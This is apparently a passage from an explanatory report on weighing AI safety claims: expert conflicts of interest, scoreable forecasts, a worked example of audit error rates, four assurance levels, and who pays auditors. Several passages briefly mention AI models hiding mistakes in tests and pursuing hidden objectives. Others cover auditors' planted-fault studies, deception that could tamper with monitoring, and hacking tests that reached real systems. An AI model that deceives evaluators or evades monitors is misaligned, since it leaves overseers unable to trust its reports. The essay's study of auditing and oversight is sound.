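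The people with the most relevant experience often work for the AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those who reported where they worked, 45% were at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies. Experts outside the companies have less of a stake in their success than employees do, but most of them can't see what happens inside the companies.

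### What the experts share

Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence if they all learned the same arguments from the same people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. The evaluators' funding comes mainly from philanthropists and AI companies, and many experts on frontier AI own shares in those companies.

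AI safety experts also move between the same employers. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. One respondent to the safety leaders' survey said that most fellowships for people entering AI safety "act as internship programmes for the labs". A former employee may know a company's weak points but may also share its assumptions about which dangers matter.

One commenter on the published results of that survey complained of an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed, told them to read memos by prominent members of the group, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos to highlight, and that many had probably answered before reading them. Even if the organiser is right, the 59 answers are not independent of one another.

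A reader can give more weight to agreement between people who have less in common. If an evaluator who thinks talk of extinction is overblown confirms that a model hid its mistakes in a test, that is better evidence than a second report from someone who expected the model to hide them.

### The interests of optimists and of those who warn

Optimists in the industry may own shares, want to sell a product, or hope to avoid regulation. People who warn of catastrophe have interests too. A safety organisation can raise more money when donors are worried, and an author can sell more books. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade says that doomsday arguments help the leading AI companies recruit certain people. He also has a connection to declare, because he sits on an advisory council at OpenAI.

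A good test of a safety claim is whether the person would have made it even if it were false. This works better than dismissing everyone with an interest, which would leave almost nobody to ask. An AI company would like to call its product safe whether or not it is, so its claim is weak evidence. Coxon gave up his job, which suggests that he meant what he said, but sincere people can be wrong. Hubinger's warning seems to go against his employer's interest, though a company that wants to be known for caution may not mind it much.

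Readers should also check whether two statements really conflict. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment "low" for its current models, while Hubinger was talking about AI over the next ten years, so both could be right.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects in the Scripps News article that scientific claims must be falsifiable. If the world survives the next decade, someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say that the other 90% happened. The same objection applies to anyone who says the risk is tiny, because another safe year would fit either estimate. Both sides can do better by making predictions that outsiders can check sooner.

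### Predictions that outsiders can now score

In October 2023, Korzekwa and other researchers at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a website that processes payments by 2028, a forecast that anyone with a coding agent can test. They also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date 13 years later, so the exact year is too unstable to plan around.

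The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made predictions that people can check against official figures. The median expert expected the FBI to report $25 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The panel also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released. It had set that rule before the suspension, so it could not choose the more convenient answer afterwards, though a critic could still call the exclusion a technicality.

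Other forecasts are harder to score. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2195, according to another commenter on the safety leaders' survey. He would deserve little credit for being right about such a wide range. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the same group's November update, whose title includes the words "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Outsiders will soon be able to check this forecast if the group defines the term precisely enough.

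Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of industry leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The next few years may also settle this disagreement.

People can also judge forecasters by how they handle their mistakes. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that a report had presented a result as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the report. A voter can give the institute some credit for the correction without knowing anything about AI.

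AI companies also have track records. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had both run hacking tests from which their models could reach real systems. This is a good reason to doubt either company's next claim that a test is sealed off, but it is weaker evidence about whether their ratings of misalignment risk are right.

### What an audit pass is worth

How much an audit adds to this evidence depends on how often the auditor passes unsafe systems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. A strict auditor and a lenient auditor both pass 98% of the safe systems, but the strict auditor passes 30% of the unsafe ones and the lenient auditor passes 80%.

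| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass, out of 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Unsafe systems that pass, out of 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Chance that a system that passes is unsafe | 30 ÷ 912 = 3.3% | 80 ÷ 962 = 8.3% |
| Chance that a system that fails is unsafe | 70 ÷ 88 = 80% | 20 ÷ 38 = 53% |

Before the audit, any one system had a 10% chance of being unsafe. A pass from the strict auditor lowers that chance to about 3.3%, while a pass from the lenient auditor hardly changes it.

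This difference could change whether a hospital should buy a system, even though the two auditors' certificates would both be marked "passed". Suppose a safe system would save the hospital $100,000 a year and an unsafe one would cost it $1.5 million. With no audit, buying the system would lose the hospital $60,000 on average. If the strict auditor has passed the system, the hospital should expect to gain about $47,000, but if the lenient one has, it should still expect to lose about $33,000.

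The result also depends on how common unsafe systems are. If half of all systems were unsafe, 23% of those that passed the strict audit would be unsafe.

All these figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. To find out how many unsafe systems an auditor passes, we would have to know which systems are unsafe, and a dangerous one may run for years without causing harm. Published reports may not show how many systems fail either. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety, but it means the public may mostly see passes.

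Repeating some audits is one way to estimate the rates. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. If the second auditor often finds serious problems that the first missed, customers should trust the first less. Customers can learn less from agreement, since both auditors may have used the same flawed test.

Another way to test auditors is to train a model to have a hidden flaw, mix it in with ordinary models, and count how often the auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not.

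Suppose an auditor misses 6 of 20 planted faults. Our best estimate is that it passes 30% of unsafe systems, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. In the example above, a system that passed would then have between a 1.3% and a 5.8% chance of being unsafe. This range is wide but still useful, because even its top is well below the lenient auditor's 8.3%.

One serious weakness of planted faults is that people can only plant faults they have thought of, and auditors may be much worse at finding the others. The estimate of an auditor's ability to find faults is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

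### The four assurance levels

Error rates are unknown, but auditors can say how much they examined. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, based on how much the auditors checked themselves and how much they took on the company's word.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system, mostly by testing it from outside, plus a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
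| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Key systems, samples of training records, past decisions and interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any model, record or decision they choose, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
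| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this plus the computer hardware, with surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, an auditor might write that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, it might write that it had repeated the company's tests and got the same results. A hospital learns much more from the second statement about whether it can believe the company.

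Brundage and colleagues call the first level "the peak of current practices in AI" and say only some very recent assessments had reached it. Outside testers usually examined models and rarely saw how the company made decisions or used AI internally. Work at the first level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other industries.

That was written in January 2026, and METR's work inside Anthropic since October has some features of higher levels, such as access close to an employee's. Readers should look for a statement of what the team examined and what it took on trust, rather than assign the work a level themselves.

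The top two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because auditors would have to show that a company had left nothing important out. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would need a reliable record of what all the company's computers had done, and the tools for this are immature. Auditors also need to see secrets that the company has good reason to protect. Engineers have tested a method that lets outsiders evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

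Even a good audit can mislead if it covers a different system from the one in use. A company may run dozens of versions of its models, and the auditor may have examined the best-behaved one. If a hospital connects an audited model to its patient records and adds its own instructions and settings, the auditor may never have seen the resulting system.

### Paying auditors, accrediting them and letting findings expire

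The Gujarat experiment suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues list possible payers, including insurers, large customers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

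Changing who pays for an audit can replace one conflict of interest with another. An insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover, and a regulator may not want to embarrass a government that has promoted AI. A levy would help only if the companies paying it had no say in choosing the auditors.

Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. A leading developer can afford a $1 million audit, but a start-up might drop a useful product rather than pay for one. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second only for the most advanced companies.

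Brundage and colleagues also want a scheme that accredits auditors, with extra certificates for specialists in fields such as biological weapons. It would also train academics, who could enlarge the pool of people without ties to the industry. The scheme could be captured, meaning that the auditors it should control come to control it. If established auditors write the entry requirements, they can keep out critics and cheaper rivals. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders significant representation on the board of the body that oversees auditors, and let several governments appoint members. That would make capture harder, but several of the paper's authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

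Each finding would also name the model version and settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade after an important change. This would prevent a company from using an audit of last year's model to advertise this year's. But nobody has agreed on what counts as an important change. Customers will learn to ignore the warnings if every small update cancels a finding, and will rely on outdated results if few updates do.

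The worst outcome would be for audits to give false comfort. Companies may learn to satisfy the checklist rather than make their systems safer, and customers may assume that an audited system is safe. Brundage and colleagues warn that almost everyone would be worse off if governments shielded companies from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. Stating the audit's level on the certificate would make false comfort less likely, but only for readers who know what the levels mean.

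### Auditors who can punish

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles and John Richards argue that to trust AI, people need to know that there are rules, that qualified outsiders check whether companies follow them, and that somebody can punish companies that don't. They disagree with researchers who think the public needs better explanations of how AI works. Most people never examine the AI systems that affect them, so detailed documents about each system will not win their trust. The documents still matter, mainly because auditors can use them.

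This fits much of the evidence. In the laboratory, making sellers liable protected buyers far better than letting buyers see what the seller had done, and factories in Gujarat cut pollution most where the regulator was likely to punish them. It also takes account of how little voters have time to read.

But an authority can only punish what it detects. A regulator with large fines and weak tests might punish companies for late paperwork and miss a dangerous model. The public would see the fines and might trust the system more than it deserved. Many Americans also doubt that their government will regulate AI well, so government backing may not increase their trust in an auditor. Some people also need explanations to make their own decisions. A patient choosing a treatment will want to know why the AI recommended it, whatever happens to the company if the recommendation is wrong.

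### Citizens who question the experts

A citizens' panel brings together ordinary people, often chosen at random, to hear experts who disagree, question them and make recommendations. The board that examined genetic research in Cambridge in 1976 worked much this way. Most members have no career in AI to protect, and they have days or weeks to study claims that other voters see only in headlines.

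Panels can also find out what people want once they understand the choices, which experts can't work out from the technology. Van der Veer and colleagues describe two British citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). For medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, the juries tended to prefer a more accurate AI system to one that provided explanations. They valued explanations more in recruitment and criminal justice.

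A panel is less likely to settle questions that the experts can't. The 22 people in the forecasters' project knew far more about AI risk than a panel could learn in a week, but they disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Panel members may side with the better speaker. Whoever chooses the witnesses and the reading can also influence the result, which was the complaint about the safety leaders' summit.

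It would make more sense to ask a panel about precautions, which is what the Cambridge board ended up judging. For example, the panel could hear from a company and an evaluator, then decide whether the company should be allowed to block the evaluator's findings. Everyone else would still have to decide whether to trust the panel, and they would have more reason to trust it if they could watch the hearings and the two sides had chosen the witnesses together.

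### Asking an AI whom to believe

The hospital's committee could paste a system card into a chatbot and ask whether to believe it. The chatbot might be very helpful with parts of the job, such as explaining terms, listing what the card leaves out, or pointing out that a company had changed a risk rating from "very low" to "low". The committee can check these answers against the documents.

Asking a chatbot for a verdict is different, because the committee then has to decide whether to trust the chatbot. Its maker may be the company that wrote the card, or a rival. Asking three chatbots may not help much, since their makers train them on much of the same text. If the worry is that a model might deceive people, its statement that it wouldn't is very weak evidence.

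People could test an AI adviser as they would a human one. They could show it two copies of a safety report that differ only in the company's name and see whether its verdict changes. They could also ask it to judge current disputes and score it once the answers emerge. Old disputes make a poor test because the AI may have read how they ended. Good results would only show that the adviser did well on questions whose answers became known, and people may not learn how likely an AI catastrophe is in time for the answer to be useful.

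### What a hospital and a voter can do now

The hospital can start by splitting the claim into parts. It can test whether the model writes good summaries. For data leaks, it can ask for an audit of the version it will use, and find out how long the auditors spent, what they couldn't see, who paid them and what would make their findings out of date. It can't check the rating of catastrophic risk, so it should record that rating in its file as the developer's opinion, not as a fact about the product, and note what outsiders examined.

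The hospital can also reduce how much depends on the claim. Suppose it requires staff to approve every change the model makes to a patient's record. This takes time, so a safe system now saves only $80,000 a year instead of $100,000. But staff catch many errors early, so an unsafe system costs $600,000 instead of $1.5 million. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the hospital can now expect to gain $12,000 on average, even without an audit. Requiring approval only works if staff really check the changes, so the hospital should insert a few deliberate mistakes, away from live records, and count how many staff catch.

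The voter can't check the claims herself, but she may not need to know which expert is right. Whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 25%, it is reasonable to support outside audits that cost each leading company a few million dollars a year, provided that the auditors are independent and someone acts on their findings. A proposal to halt AI development is harder to judge. A halt would also mean giving up large benefits, so the size of the risk matters much more, and so does whether a halt would reduce it. She can reasonably be confident in supporting audits while remaining undecided about a halt.

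When a politician says that a model has passed an independent audit, a member of the public can ask who chose the auditor and whether the auditor would have been free to publish a failing result.
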